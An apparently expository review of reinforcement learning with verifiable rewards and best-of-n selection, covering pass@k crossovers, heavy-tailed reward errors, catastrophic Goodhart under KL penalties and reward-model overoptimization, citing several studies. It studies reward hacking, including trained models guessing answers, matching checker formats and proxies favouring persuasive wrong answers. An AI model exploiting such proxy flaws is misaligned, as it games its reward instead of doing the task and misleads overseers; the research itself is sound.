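Much recent training uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward is 1 if a program accepts the output's answer and 0 otherwise. With this reward, the exact optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). If that factor is 9, a question the model answered correctly 10% of the time becomes one it answers correctly half the time. The probabilities of all correct outputs rise by the same factor, so no correct solution becomes rarer. A model that followed the formula exactly would therefore be at least as likely as before to solve a problem in any given number of attempts.

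Real training cannot apply the formula separately to each prompt, because all prompts share the same parameters. It also has to learn from small samples. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), draws a group of outputs for each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. It then makes above-average outputs more likely and below-average ones less likely. If every output in the group fails, all the rewards equal the average and the prompt provides essentially no signal. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) calculates that when 1% of a model's outputs are correct, a group of eight contains no correct output 92% of the time. Meanwhile, updates from other prompts change the parameters and can make the correct outputs even rarer before training rewards one.

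When a model uses the same probabilities for every problem, training can reduce the number of problems it solves over repeated attempts. Suppose 90% of problems can be solved only by method A and the other 10% only by method B. The model cannot tell which method a problem needs, so it tries A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. It solves 74% of problems in one attempt and 99.7% within sixteen. If training raises A's share to 99.5%, single-attempt success rises to 90%, but success within sixteen attempts falls to 91% because the model rarely tries B.

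*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) generalises this. If each method is the only one that solves some set of prompts, every update that raises average single-attempt success must make some prompt harder. If the model could instead adjust to each prompt independently, following the exact gradient, no prompt would become harder. Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve. But the theorem assumes an idealised update that changes only how often the model uses each method, not how often each method succeeds on a given prompt. It therefore cannot rule out that real training teaches a model to carry out a method more reliably.

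Greater reliability could take a model outside its practical reach. Suppose a solution needs 50 correct steps and the reference model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently. It completes the solution about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the model succeeds 61% of the time. Each step has changed little, but the complete solution has a weight of more than 40,000.

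### Testing whether real updates only reweight

Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent outputs is correct, averaged over a set of problems. If c of the N outputs sampled for a problem are correct, the unbiased estimate for that problem is 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k). At large k, pass@k indicates what fraction of the problems the model can solve in k attempts. If training only reweights the original model's outputs, the original model should be able to solve the problems the trained model solves, given enough attempts.

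*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts.

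The gap grew with training. These are their results for a 7-billion-parameter model on held-out problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The same thing happened on the problems used for training, where pass@1 rose from 9.9% to 42.5% and pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%.

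Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition with 30 problems, the original model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the original solved 19 of those. The original model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems, comparable to the probability of its own more typical answers.

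With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in the school mathematics set GSM8K. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so luck explains little of the original model's success on these problems.

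Wu and colleagues counted gains and losses question by question, with up to thousands of attempts at each. A later version of ProRL solved 2,436 questions in mathematics, science, programming and factual recall. The original model solved 2,388 of these, or 98%, so ProRL gained 48 questions, but it lost 175 others that the original had solved. Some gains and losses are due to chance, because a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may not solve it in a given sample, but chance would not readily explain such a large imbalance. Losses exceeded gains in all eight of their model comparisons, though one 14-billion-parameter model lost only 23 questions and gained 16.

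Training does not always cause these losses. Wu and colleagues trained one model on the same mathematics dataset in two ways, by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning. With 256 attempts per problem, the fine-tuned version solved at least as many problems as the original model on all six benchmarks, while the reinforcement-learning version solved fewer than the original on four. Yue and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's written reasoning solved more problems than its original at every k. Supervised examples like these add solutions from outside the reference distribution, which selecting from the model's own outputs cannot do.

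### Token limits and other causes of apparent crossovers

The point at which the original model overtakes the trained one is called a crossover, and whether one appears can depend on how long the test lets outputs be. Evaluators cap the length of each output and normally mark an unfinished answer as wrong. *When pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tested DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the original model it was trained from on the same 1,000 problems with three caps. There was no crossover at 8,000 tokens, one within sampling error at 16,000, and a statistically supported one at 32,000.

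Here the short cap hid the crossover because it cut off 31% of the original model's answers but only 12% of DeepScaleR's. A cap can also put trained models at a disadvantage. On programming problems, a 2,000-token limit cut off more of the trained models' answers than the original's, and two models that had beaten the original with one attempt under an 8,000-token limit fell behind it at every k up to 64.

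Sampling error also makes it hard to establish that two pass@k curves cross. Estimates for neighbouring values of k reuse the same outputs, so separate error bars at each k are not enough. Yang required simultaneous evidence of a lead at some small k and a deficit at some larger k. Of nine public models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, only one met this standard, narrowly, and it failed after correction for multiple comparisons. That model was one of four in the test that Yue and colleagues had also studied, all of which had visible crossovers.

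That result is weaker evidence against crossovers than it may appear. Yang calculates that the test on ProRL, one of the nine, would have detected a crossover of the estimated size only 14% of the time. On 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens, ProRL and DeepScaleR both had clear crossovers. ProRL led its original model by 11.4 points with one attempt and trailed it by 2.1 points with 128. The results did not establish a loss for two 7-billion-parameter models. Yang also trained four versions of a single model in controlled GRPO runs. All four fell behind the original at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096, while a version trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout.

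Crossovers therefore occur, but they are smaller and less general than the early curves suggested. Yang also found that they come from a small group of problems. The original model solved two AIME problems equally often, each in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. The exact formula for a 0/1 reward would have multiplied the odds of solving each problem by the same factor, so real training changes the odds less uniformly than the formula describes.

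The solve rate fell to zero in this way on about 2–3% of the problems that the original model could solve. On these, the trained models kept returning the same wrong answer, often the original model's most common mistake. Most of the problems remained unsolved even when Yang started the models off with up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution. This is still reweighting in the sense of practical reach, but some of the probability moved to an error the original model already made, even though the reward favoured only correct answers.

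### Evidence that training reaches new solutions

Other results suggest that training can do more than reweight outputs the original model already produces. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence for and against this. The ProRL paper reports solutions that sampling from the original model did not reach, especially on tasks where that model had struggled. Other researchers obtained broader coverage by giving extra reward to correct outputs to which the model assigned low probability. Tu and colleagues also warn that some reported gains come from allowing the trained model more attempts than the original.

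Wu and colleagues confirmed that ProRL outperforms the original model on a few puzzle tasks when both get the same number of attempts. On graph colouring with 20 vertices, ProRL solved 88% of problems in one attempt and the original solved none. Yet the original solved 90% when it had 4,096 attempts, so it could already produce most of these solutions, but only rarely. The evidence for an advantage is stronger on boxnet, a planning task where ProRL solved 49% of problems and the original 35%, each with 16,384 attempts per problem. Doubling the original's attempts from 8,192 to 16,384 added only 1.3 points. If every further doubling added as much, the original would need tens of millions of attempts to reach 49%.

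ProRL's extra boxnet solutions are out of practical reach for anyone who can draw only thousands of samples. Wu and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the model to combine steps it could already perform separately, as in the 50-step example. They also suggest that the model may have learned to write answers in the form the checker accepts, so some of the new solutions would be new only in format. They had already corrected for the formatting problems they noticed, but they did not test either explanation directly.

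Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured how many of a model's short word sequences had appeared in its earlier correct outputs and how many had never appeared before. As training went on, reuse increased and new sequences became less common. This fits the reweighting account only loosely, because the stock of sequences already seen grows throughout training, so the share of new ones would tend to fall anyway. A model can also still make a new argument from familiar phrases.

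In the same experiments, one model clearly moved outside the reference model's practical reach, and its outputs got worse. Tang and colleagues trained this 8-billion-parameter model only by lowering the probability of its incorrect outputs. This moved probability away from likely tokens without specifying where it should go, and the model eventually produced garbled characters. When they trained the same model only on its correct outputs, it learned to guess answers without working through the problem.

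All of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. They do not show what much larger models or longer training runs can reach.

### Where a mild update ends

An update is mild here if nearly all of the updated model's outputs are of kinds within the original model's practical reach. The number of training steps is a poor guide to this. In one run by Wu and colleagues, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 on an olympiad benchmark after 30 steps, and had gained 5 and lost 61 after 300. In a single run by Zhou, pass@1 was 25.0% at both step 300 and step 1,000, while pass@256 fell from 70.2% to 68.4%, so the later training reduced the model's range without improving its single attempts.

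The KL divergence from the original model gives a partial guarantee by limiting how common a rare kind of output can become, because grouping outputs into kinds can never increase the divergence. If a kind makes up 1 in 1,000 of the original model's outputs, it can make up at most 4% of the new model's outputs after an update of 0.1 nats, 13% after 0.5 nats and 39% after 2 nats. The limit reaches 100% at log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. An update of up to about half a nat is therefore mild by this standard for most of the new model's outputs, and the small-step formula is also accurate in that range.

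At this threshold, a KL divergence above 6.9 nats no longer rules anything out. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning could usually reach about 10 nats, which is above that limit, before true quality began to fall. As the recited answer showed, a large divergence also doesn't prove that a model has left its practical reach.

Beyond that point, finding out requires sampling the original model and counting. The pass@k studies did this for correct solutions, and the same procedure works for exploits. Suppose an updated model uses some trick to satisfy the proxy in 30% of its outputs. If the trick never appears in 3,000 samples from the original model on the same prompts, its original frequency was below about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. If that is the threshold for mild reweighting, the update has gone beyond it. If the trick appears in a few dozen of the samples, training has only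 made an existing behaviour more common.

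## Why true quality can fall when no output is new

Whether selection helps depends on how good the reference model's outputs are at each proxy rank, which the KL divergence does not measure. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of the outputs at rank u. With a good proxy, Q rises all the way from u = 0 to u = 1. If Q falls near u = 1, the highest-scoring outputs are worse on average than those ranked slightly below them, and strong selection favours the worse ones.

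### From quality by rank to the quality of best-of-n

Best-of-n multiplies the frequency of outputs at rank u by n·u^(n−1), so the average quality of the selected output is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·n·u^(n−1) du

In the three-answer example, Q is 0 up to rank 0.36, 1 from there to 0.96, and 0 above that. The integral is 0.96^n − 0.36^n, the same share of correct answers as before.

As n grows, V(n) depends on a narrower band at the top of the ranking. The selected output comes from the top 1/n of ranks with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, which is about 63% for large n, and from the top 3/n about 95% of the time. At n = 64, nearly half of the selected outputs come from the top 1% of ranks. A benchmark that uses ordinary pairs of outputs hardly tests the reward model on that 1%.

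The effect of one more draw has its own formula. The extra draw matters only if it beats the best of the first n. The chance that the best so far is below rank u and the new draw is above it is u^n·(1 − u), and moving past rank u changes quality by however much Q changes there. Adding up these changes gives

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ u^n·(1 − u) dQ(u)

where dQ(u) is the change in Q at rank u. The factor u^n·(1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the next draw after the 99th depends mostly on how Q behaves around the 99th percentile. In the three-answer example, Q goes up by 1 at rank 0.36 and down by 1 at rank 0.96, so an extra draw changes accuracy by 0.64·0.36^n − 0.04·0.96^n. This is positive for n = 1 and 2 and negative from n = 3 onwards, so accuracy peaks at three draws.

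### Quality turns down only if the curve does

If Q never falls, every term in the second formula is zero or positive, so no extra draw can lower average quality. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that V(n) has at most as many turning points as Q.

If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(n) also has at most one peak. As n grows, the factor u^n shrinks more slowly at high ranks than at low ones, so each extra draw gives the falling part of Q more weight relative to the rising part. Once an extra draw fails to raise V(n), no later draw will raise it either. For very large n, V(n) approaches the value of Q at the top of the ranking.

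Quality can fall from the start even when Q rises and then falls. Suppose 10% of answers are plainly wrong, 60% are correct and 30% are persuasive but wrong, and the proxy ranks them in that order from lowest to highest. Q rises and then falls, but accuracy with n draws is 0.7^n − 0.1^n. Because persuasive wrong answers are so common, accuracy drops from 60% with one draw to 48% with two and keeps dropping as n grows.

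When quality is averaged over many prompts, the theorem applies to the average of their curves. This average can change direction several times even if each prompt's curve does so only once, for example when easy prompts peak at low ranks and hard prompts at high ones. The rule of stopping at the first unhelpful draw may then fail.

### Rare defects and small samples

Suppose two proxies have the same curve except in the top fraction δ of ranks. Best-of-n can give different average quality for the two only when at least one of the n draws falls in that top fraction. Gui and colleagues conclude that

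|V(n) − V′(n)| ≤ range·(1 − (1 − δ)^n) ≤ range·n·δ

where V′ belongs to the second proxy and the range is the difference between the best and worst possible quality. A defect in the top fraction δ therefore has little effect until n is close to 1/δ.

For example, let half of a model's answers be plainly wrong, 49.9% correct and 0.1% persuasive but wrong, with the proxy again ranking them in that order. In random pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the proxy prefers the correct one 99.8% of the time. Accuracy under best-of-n is 0.999^n − 0.5^n:

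| n | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49.9% |
| 9 | 98.9% |
| 32 | 96.8% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

The peak is at n = 9, but a developer who stopped at 32 draws would see a loss of only two percentage points and could easily mistake it for sampling error. Gui and colleagues show that this problem has no complete solution, because however good the results are up to some n, another curve can match them as closely as one likes and still lose the whole benefit of selection at a larger n.

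A similar bound applies to checkers that only accept or reject. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) considers a verifier that accepts correct answers with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f. With n candidates, the false acceptances lower the success rate by at most n·f, averaged over tasks, so small budgets give nearly the same results as a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer. Large budgets run into a ceiling. If p is the chance that a candidate is correct, the share of accepted candidates that are correct is

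τ·p/(τ·p + (1 − p)·f)

Drawing more answers makes it more likely that the verifier accepts at least one, but it doesn't change the share of accepted answers that are correct. If the model solves a task once in 100 attempts and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, only about half of the accepted answers are correct. Accuracy levels off without falling, because all accepted answers get the same score.

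### Errors that are independent of quality

The next question is what kind of error makes Q bend down. The simplest model of an imperfect proxy is

proxy score = true quality + error

with an error that is independent of quality. Gui and colleagues show that if quality is bounded, the outcome for large n depends on how quickly very large errors become rare.

Take quality to be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with score s is either correct with an error of s − 1 or wrong with an error of s. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is correct are the original odds multiplied by

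(probability density of an error of s − 1)/(probability density of an error of s)

For Gaussian errors with standard deviation 1, this ratio is exp(s − ½), which grows without limit. An error of 8 is so much rarer than an error of 7 that an answer scoring 8 is almost certainly correct. For Laplace errors, whose density falls off as exp(−|error|/b), the ratio is exp(1/b) at every score above 1, so all scores above 1 are equally good evidence of quality. For heavy-tailed errors, such as those from a Student-t distribution, the ratio returns to 1 as the score grows. The Student-t resembles a Gaussian in the middle, but extreme values are much more common, especially when its parameter ν is small. With ν = 3, an error of 100 is nearly as likely as an error of 99, so a score of 100 gives almost no information about which answers are correct.

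The table gives the probability that an answer is correct at each score, when half of all answers are correct:

| Error | Score 2 | Score 4 | Score 8 | Score 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 97% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Laplace, b = 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 75% | 71% | 62% | 56% |

Best-of-n returns higher scores as n grows, so its accuracy follows the rows from left to right. With Gaussian errors, accuracy keeps rising towards 100%, but slowly, because the top score grows only with the square root of log n. With Laplace errors, it soon reaches the 73% plateau. With these Student-t errors, it peaks at about 72% at n = 11, then falls to about 65% at n = 100, 58% at n = 1,000 and 52% at n = 100,000. As it falls, its advantage over random choice shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), so halving that advantage takes about eight times as many draws.

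The position of the peak depends mainly on the tail of the error distribution. For ν = 1, 3 and 5, Gui and colleagues calculate peaks at 5, 11 and 22–24 draws, and tripling the size of the errors hardly moves them. In their simulations with ν between 2.5 and 6, a higher correlation between proxy and quality made the fall smaller and later, but quality still began to fall before n = 512 at every correlation they tried, from 0.5 to 0.95. With ν = 30, quality was still rising at n = 512. The theory predicts that it would eventually fall too, but only at an n beyond the simulation's range.

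These cases follow from a general condition. If the logarithm of the error density never curves upwards, as with Laplace and Gaussian errors, Q never falls, whatever the distribution of quality. If it curves upwards anywhere, Q falls over part of its range for some mix of good and bad outputs. If 99.9% of errors are Gaussian and the rest are heavy-tailed, the extreme scores eventually come almost entirely from the heavy-tailed 0.1%, and quality returns to the reference average. A smaller heavy-tailed share only delays this.

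Errors that are independent of quality can remove the benefit of selection, but they can't make best-of-n worse on average than random choice. For any fixed error, a better output gets a higher score and so a larger weight. This means the weight, averaged over errors, never decreases as quality rises. If the selected outputs are worse on average than random ones, either the error depends on quality in some way or the proxy isn't the sum of quality and error.

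### Errors that are larger on bad outputs

A reward model's errors may well depend on the quality of the output. Wrong answers can range from obvious nonsense to polished arguments with a hidden flaw, so their scores may vary more than those of correct answers. Gui and colleagues show that this difference in variation alone can reverse the favourable result for Gaussian errors.

Suppose half of the answers are correct, with proxy scores that average 1 and have a standard deviation of 1. The other half are wrong, with scores that average 0 and have a standard deviation of 2. The proxy scores the correct answer higher in 67% of random pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, and its errors average zero for both groups. An answer with a score of 1 is correct 69% of the time. This falls to 45% at a score of 3 and 1.5% at a score of 5, because wrong answers reach such high scores more often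 than correct ones.

| n | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 16 | 40% |
| 64 | 16% |

Selection has lost its whole benefit by the eighth draw, and further draws make it worse than choosing at random.

In general, if errors are Gaussian and their standard deviation is largest at one level of quality, the selected outputs converge on that level. The logarithm of a Gaussian density contains the term −s²/(2σ²), where s is the proxy score and σ is the standard deviation of the error. At high scores this term, which depends on the spread of the errors, outweighs the effect of quality, which grows only in proportion to s. If the spread is greatest for the worst outputs, best-of-n converges on the worst outputs. Gui and colleagues also simulated this case, and in one run where selection failed, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

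For answers that are either right or wrong, the same reasoning works without any assumption about the error. The odds that an answer with a given high score is correct equal the reference model's odds of a correct answer times the ratio of how often correct answers get that score to how often wrong ones do. If this ratio falls to zero as the score rises, so does accuracy. Neither overall averages nor the shape of the combined score distribution for correct and wrong answers determines this ratio.

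### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

Heavy-tailed errors also cause problems in reinforcement learning, but in a different way. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether a penalty on KL divergence from the reference model protects against errors in the reward. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than every exponential in t. They prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

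The construction raises the probability of a few outputs with enormous rewards but keeps them rare. Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. Rewards above 1,000 then have probability one in a billion and average 1,500. If an updated model produces them 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference model, its average reward rises by about 15, while the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats. If it instead produces rewards above a million in one output out of 100,000, the average reward still rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. As the reward threshold rises, the original probability of exceeding it falls, but the divergence depends only on the logarithm of that probability, multiplied by the updated model's probability, which also falls.

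If the extreme rewards come from error, nearly all of the added reward is worthless. Kwa and colleagues prove that when true quality is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference model's average as the divergence approaches zero. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the result is a lack of improvement rather than outright harm.

With heavy-tailed errors, true quality under best-of-n also ends up at the reference average, but for a different reason. The KL penalty keeps quality the same by leaving almost all outputs unchanged, whereas best-of-n changes almost every output but selects them by scores that no longer reflect quality. The rare outputs in the construction have weights of 10 million or more, while best-of-n can't give any output a weight above n. Compressing the reward into a fixed range without changing the order of the outputs removes the problem under a KL penalty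 but doesn't affect best-of-n, which depends only on the order. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online post on the same result, suggests bounding the reward in this way or limiting how far training can raise the odds of any action.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training would produce them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow during training, which could allow true quality to rise. A reader of the post objected that training could only reinforce extreme rewards that had occurred during training, and that developers would easily notice such outliers. The reply conceded part of this, and the post now describes the failure as difficult, rather than impossible, to see in the model's actions.

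The evidence so far suggests that current reward models are not heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score 30,000 random token sequences, and used one of the two to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked roughly Gaussian, though one of the random-token tests was ambiguous. They also searched directly for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the best one in 1% of outputs would have increased the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. A more powerful search might find larger rewards. Strictly, no such score can be heavy-tailed, because a model with a limited context length has finitely many possible inputs, so the relevant question is whether the scores behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that optimisation can reach.

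Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for light-tailed errors that are independent of quality. If quality has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises it without limit. One of their examples shows that light tails are not enough without independence. In it, quality follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy has a Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when quality is between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. The proxy is unbiased at every level of quality, yet as the selection threshold rises, the average quality of outputs above it returns to 0. Mediocre outputs with large errors reach extreme scores more often than excellent outputs without errors, just as the wrong answers did in the previous section.

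### Four possible curves

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) sort the possible effects of stronger selection into four curves and link each to the slope of Q at the two ends of the ranking.

| True quality as selection increases | Their name | Slope of Q at the lowest ranks | Slope of Q at the highest ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | Monotonic improvement | Zero or positive | Zero or positive |
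| Rise, then fall | Reward hacking | Positive | Negative |
| Fall, then rise | Reward grokking | Negative | Positive |
| Immediate fall | Immediate decline | Zero or negative | Zero or negative |

True quality could fall and then rise as the number of draws grows if a proxy scored polished wrong answers above plainly written correct ones but scored excellent correct answers highest. With a few draws, the highest-scoring output would usually be a polished wrong answer, but with many draws it would be an excellent correct one.

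According to the theorem behind this table, titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", quality changes direction at most once as selection increases. If this were always true, a developer who had found a peak in quality could be sure that stronger selection wouldn't lead to a better one. Despite its title, the theorem doesn't prove that quality must eventually fall, because steady gain is one of its four outcomes.

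Accuracy under best-of-n can change direction more than once as n grows. Suppose that in the original three-answer example, the top 0.1% of the ranking consists of correct answers, with the persuasive wrong ones just below. Accuracy is then 0.96^n − 0.36^n + 1 − 0.999^n. It rises from 60% with one draw to 84% with three, falls to 11% with 100, then rises again to 63% with 1,000 and 99% with 5,000.

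The error is in the proof by Khalaf and colleagues, which relies on a classical theorem that limits how often an average can change sign when the function being averaged stays fixed. In their proof, that function changes with n, so the theorem doesn't apply. Gui and colleagues obtain the correct limit by working with the changes in Q, which are the same for every n. Quality can turn as often as Q does, so a second turn can be ruled out only if Q turns no more than once.

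The slopes are also less informative than the table suggests. The slope at the top determines whether quality eventually rises or falls, but the slope at the lowest ranks doesn't determine whether the first few draws help. This is because the effect of a second draw depends on the factor u·(1 − u), which is largest in the middle of the ranking and zero at the bottom. In the earlier example with 30% persuasive wrong answers, Q rose before it fell, yet quality fell from the start.

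### The dispute over why reward models fail at high scores

These theorems show what shape of curve produces a fall, but not why a trained reward model would have such a curve. Gao and colleagues address this using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart effects. Two of its categories matter most here.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise in the proxy. Selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors, so the true gain is smaller than the gain in score. If quality and an independent error are both Gaussian, the expected true gain is the gain in proxy score multiplied by

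Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(error))

With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. The real fraction is always positive, so this kind of noise can slow improvement but never reverse it. Since Gao and colleagues observed a reversal, they concluded that another kind of noise or another Goodhart effect must be involved.

In principle, errors that are independent of quality would also be enough. The post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* studied such errors and found that selection can lose all its benefit if they are heavy-tailed.

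Gao and colleagues instead favour extremal Goodhart, in which a relationship that holds for ordinary outputs breaks down for extreme ones. They give the example of a reward model trained on answers where longer is always better. It learns to score longer answers higher, and selection then produces answers so long that the extra length adds no quality. On their account, optimisation moves the outputs away from those the reward model was trained on, and its scores become unreliable there.

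This explanation needs a qualification for best-of-n. Every selected output comes from the reference model, and Q describes only that model's outputs. If quality falls, the proxy must already be wrong about some outputs the model produces without any selection. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* reaches a compatible conclusion in its bound on how far the win rate of best-of-n can fall short of a better policy's. One term of the bound grows with n because, with more draws, the learned and true rewards are more likely to disagree on the selected output.

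Gao and colleagues trained their proxy reward models on comparisons between pairs of the language model's own outputs, typically 90,000 comparisons and so 180,000 outputs. For any fixed ranking, about 180 of those outputs would be expected to fall in the top thousandth for their prompt, and only about three in the top 1/60,000. They tested best-of-n up to n = 60,000, where the result depends mainly on outputs so rare that the proxy's training data contained almost no examples of them. These outputs are "outside the training distribution" only in the sense that they are very rare within it.

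Khalaf and colleagues showed that errors on rare outputs are enough to make true reward fall. They generated 60,000 responses to a single summarisation prompt and built a proxy that matched the true reward exactly, except among the top-scoring responses, where higher proxy scores meant lower true reward. As n grew, true reward rose and then fell. Because they added the error by hand, the experiment doesn't show that trained reward models fail this way.

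Kwa and colleagues offer a related explanation for the reversal that Gao and colleagues observed. The open reward models that Kwa's team tested looked light-tailed, and light-tailed errors don't make quality fall if they are independent of it. The team therefore suspects that error and quality depend on each other. Outputs with large errors may have features that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. The team adds that OpenAI's reward models might instead have heavier tails than the open ones. Dependence between error and quality is compatible with either account, because it describes the pattern of the errors without explaining what caused them.

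Gao and colleagues' explanation is more plausible for reinforcement learning, which can train a model to produce outputs that the reference model would almost never produce. One way to separate the two causes would be to compare the true quality of outputs from the trained model and the reference model that have the same proxy score on the same prompt. If the trained model's outputs were clearly worse, their unfamiliarity would be causing additional harm. If quality were the same, the errors that the proxy already makes on rare reference outputs would be enough to explain the decline.

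For best-of-n, the test would have to use only the reference model's outputs. Researchers could draw a large fresh sample, take the outputs in a narrow band of high proxy ranks, and check whether those least similar to the reward model's training examples are also the worst. They could also retrain the reward model with additional labelled outputs from the top of the ranking, and compare the result with adding the same number of random ones. If a lack of similar examples causes the errors, adding top-ranked outputs should improve Q near u = 1 far more than adding random ones. If Q still falls near u = 1 after the reward model is trained on many top-ranked outputs, the more likely cause is that it can't distinguish good answers from bad ones there, or that the labels are wrong.

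## Experiments on selection by an imperfect score

To observe a decline in true quality, an experimenter needs a reliable way to estimate it, usually a stronger reward model or a program that checks answers. The experimenter also needs enough outputs per prompt to reach the ranks where the proxy no longer tracks quality.

### The 2022 scaling laws

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the standard. They labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs from a language model with it, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and used them as proxies. In most runs, the language model was a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 answering general instructions.

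They selected outputs by best-of-n with n up to 60,000, and afterwards shifted the scores so that the reference model's average was zero. The standard's score rose and then fell, while the proxy's kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the standard's score with

R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

α is the curve's initial slope, and β measures how strongly the curve bends down. The square root suits the early part of the curve because, for a small update, the KL divergence grows as the square of the gain in average score.

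The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d = α/(2β)

The KL divergence at the peak is therefore α²/(4β²), and the score there is α²/(4β). By the formula, α/(2β) is the value of d at the peak, though one of the paper's captions gives it as the maximum score. The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

Past the peak, the gain declines very gradually as n increases. If the gain peaks at d*, the share of the peak gain that remains at d is 1 − (d/d* − 1)². The table shows this share for a proxy whose peak is at n = 32.

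| n | KL divergence (nats) | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 75% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 91% |
| 32 | 2.50 | 100% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 71% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0% |

Doubling the number of draws past the peak costs less than 2% of the gain, which few experiments could distinguish from noise.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and only then tested it on best-of-60,000. The fit held, which is better evidence than a curve fitted after the fact. The formula cannot hold for every n, because it falls without limit, whereas best-of-n can never do worse than the reference model's worst outputs.

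Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so quality fell later and from a higher peak. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were barely better than chance. The number of different comparisons mattered more than the amount of training. Training once on four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. A larger language model (6 billion parameters) gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

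These curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave quite differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer selected with a 12-million-parameter proxy was a sponge at n = 10 (scored 0.48 by the standard), a tornado from n = 100 to n = 1,000 (−0.34), and a pothole at n = 30,000 (0.55). The standard scored the pothole above the sponge, which is the usual answer, so it makes errors too. This kind of experiment cannot detect errors that the standard shares with the proxy.

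### Reinforcement learning and the cost in KL divergence

For reinforcement learning, the best-fitting formula was

R(d) = d·(α − β·log d)

The predicted gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls to zero when d is e times larger, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues do not expect it to hold for very small updates.

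Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, and its quality began to fall at a larger KL divergence. The two methods' curves looked much more alike when plotted against proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first gave a lower true score than best-of-n for the same proxy score, but it later reached a higher peak.

The exact solution to the objective, derived earlier, needs slightly less divergence than best-of-n. The extra divergence arises because real training also changes the model in ways that do not affect the score. A limit of, say, 5 nats therefore allows different amounts of optimisation for the two methods.

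Adding a KL penalty did not help in these experiments either. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the model's proxy score but not its gold-standard score, so it had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

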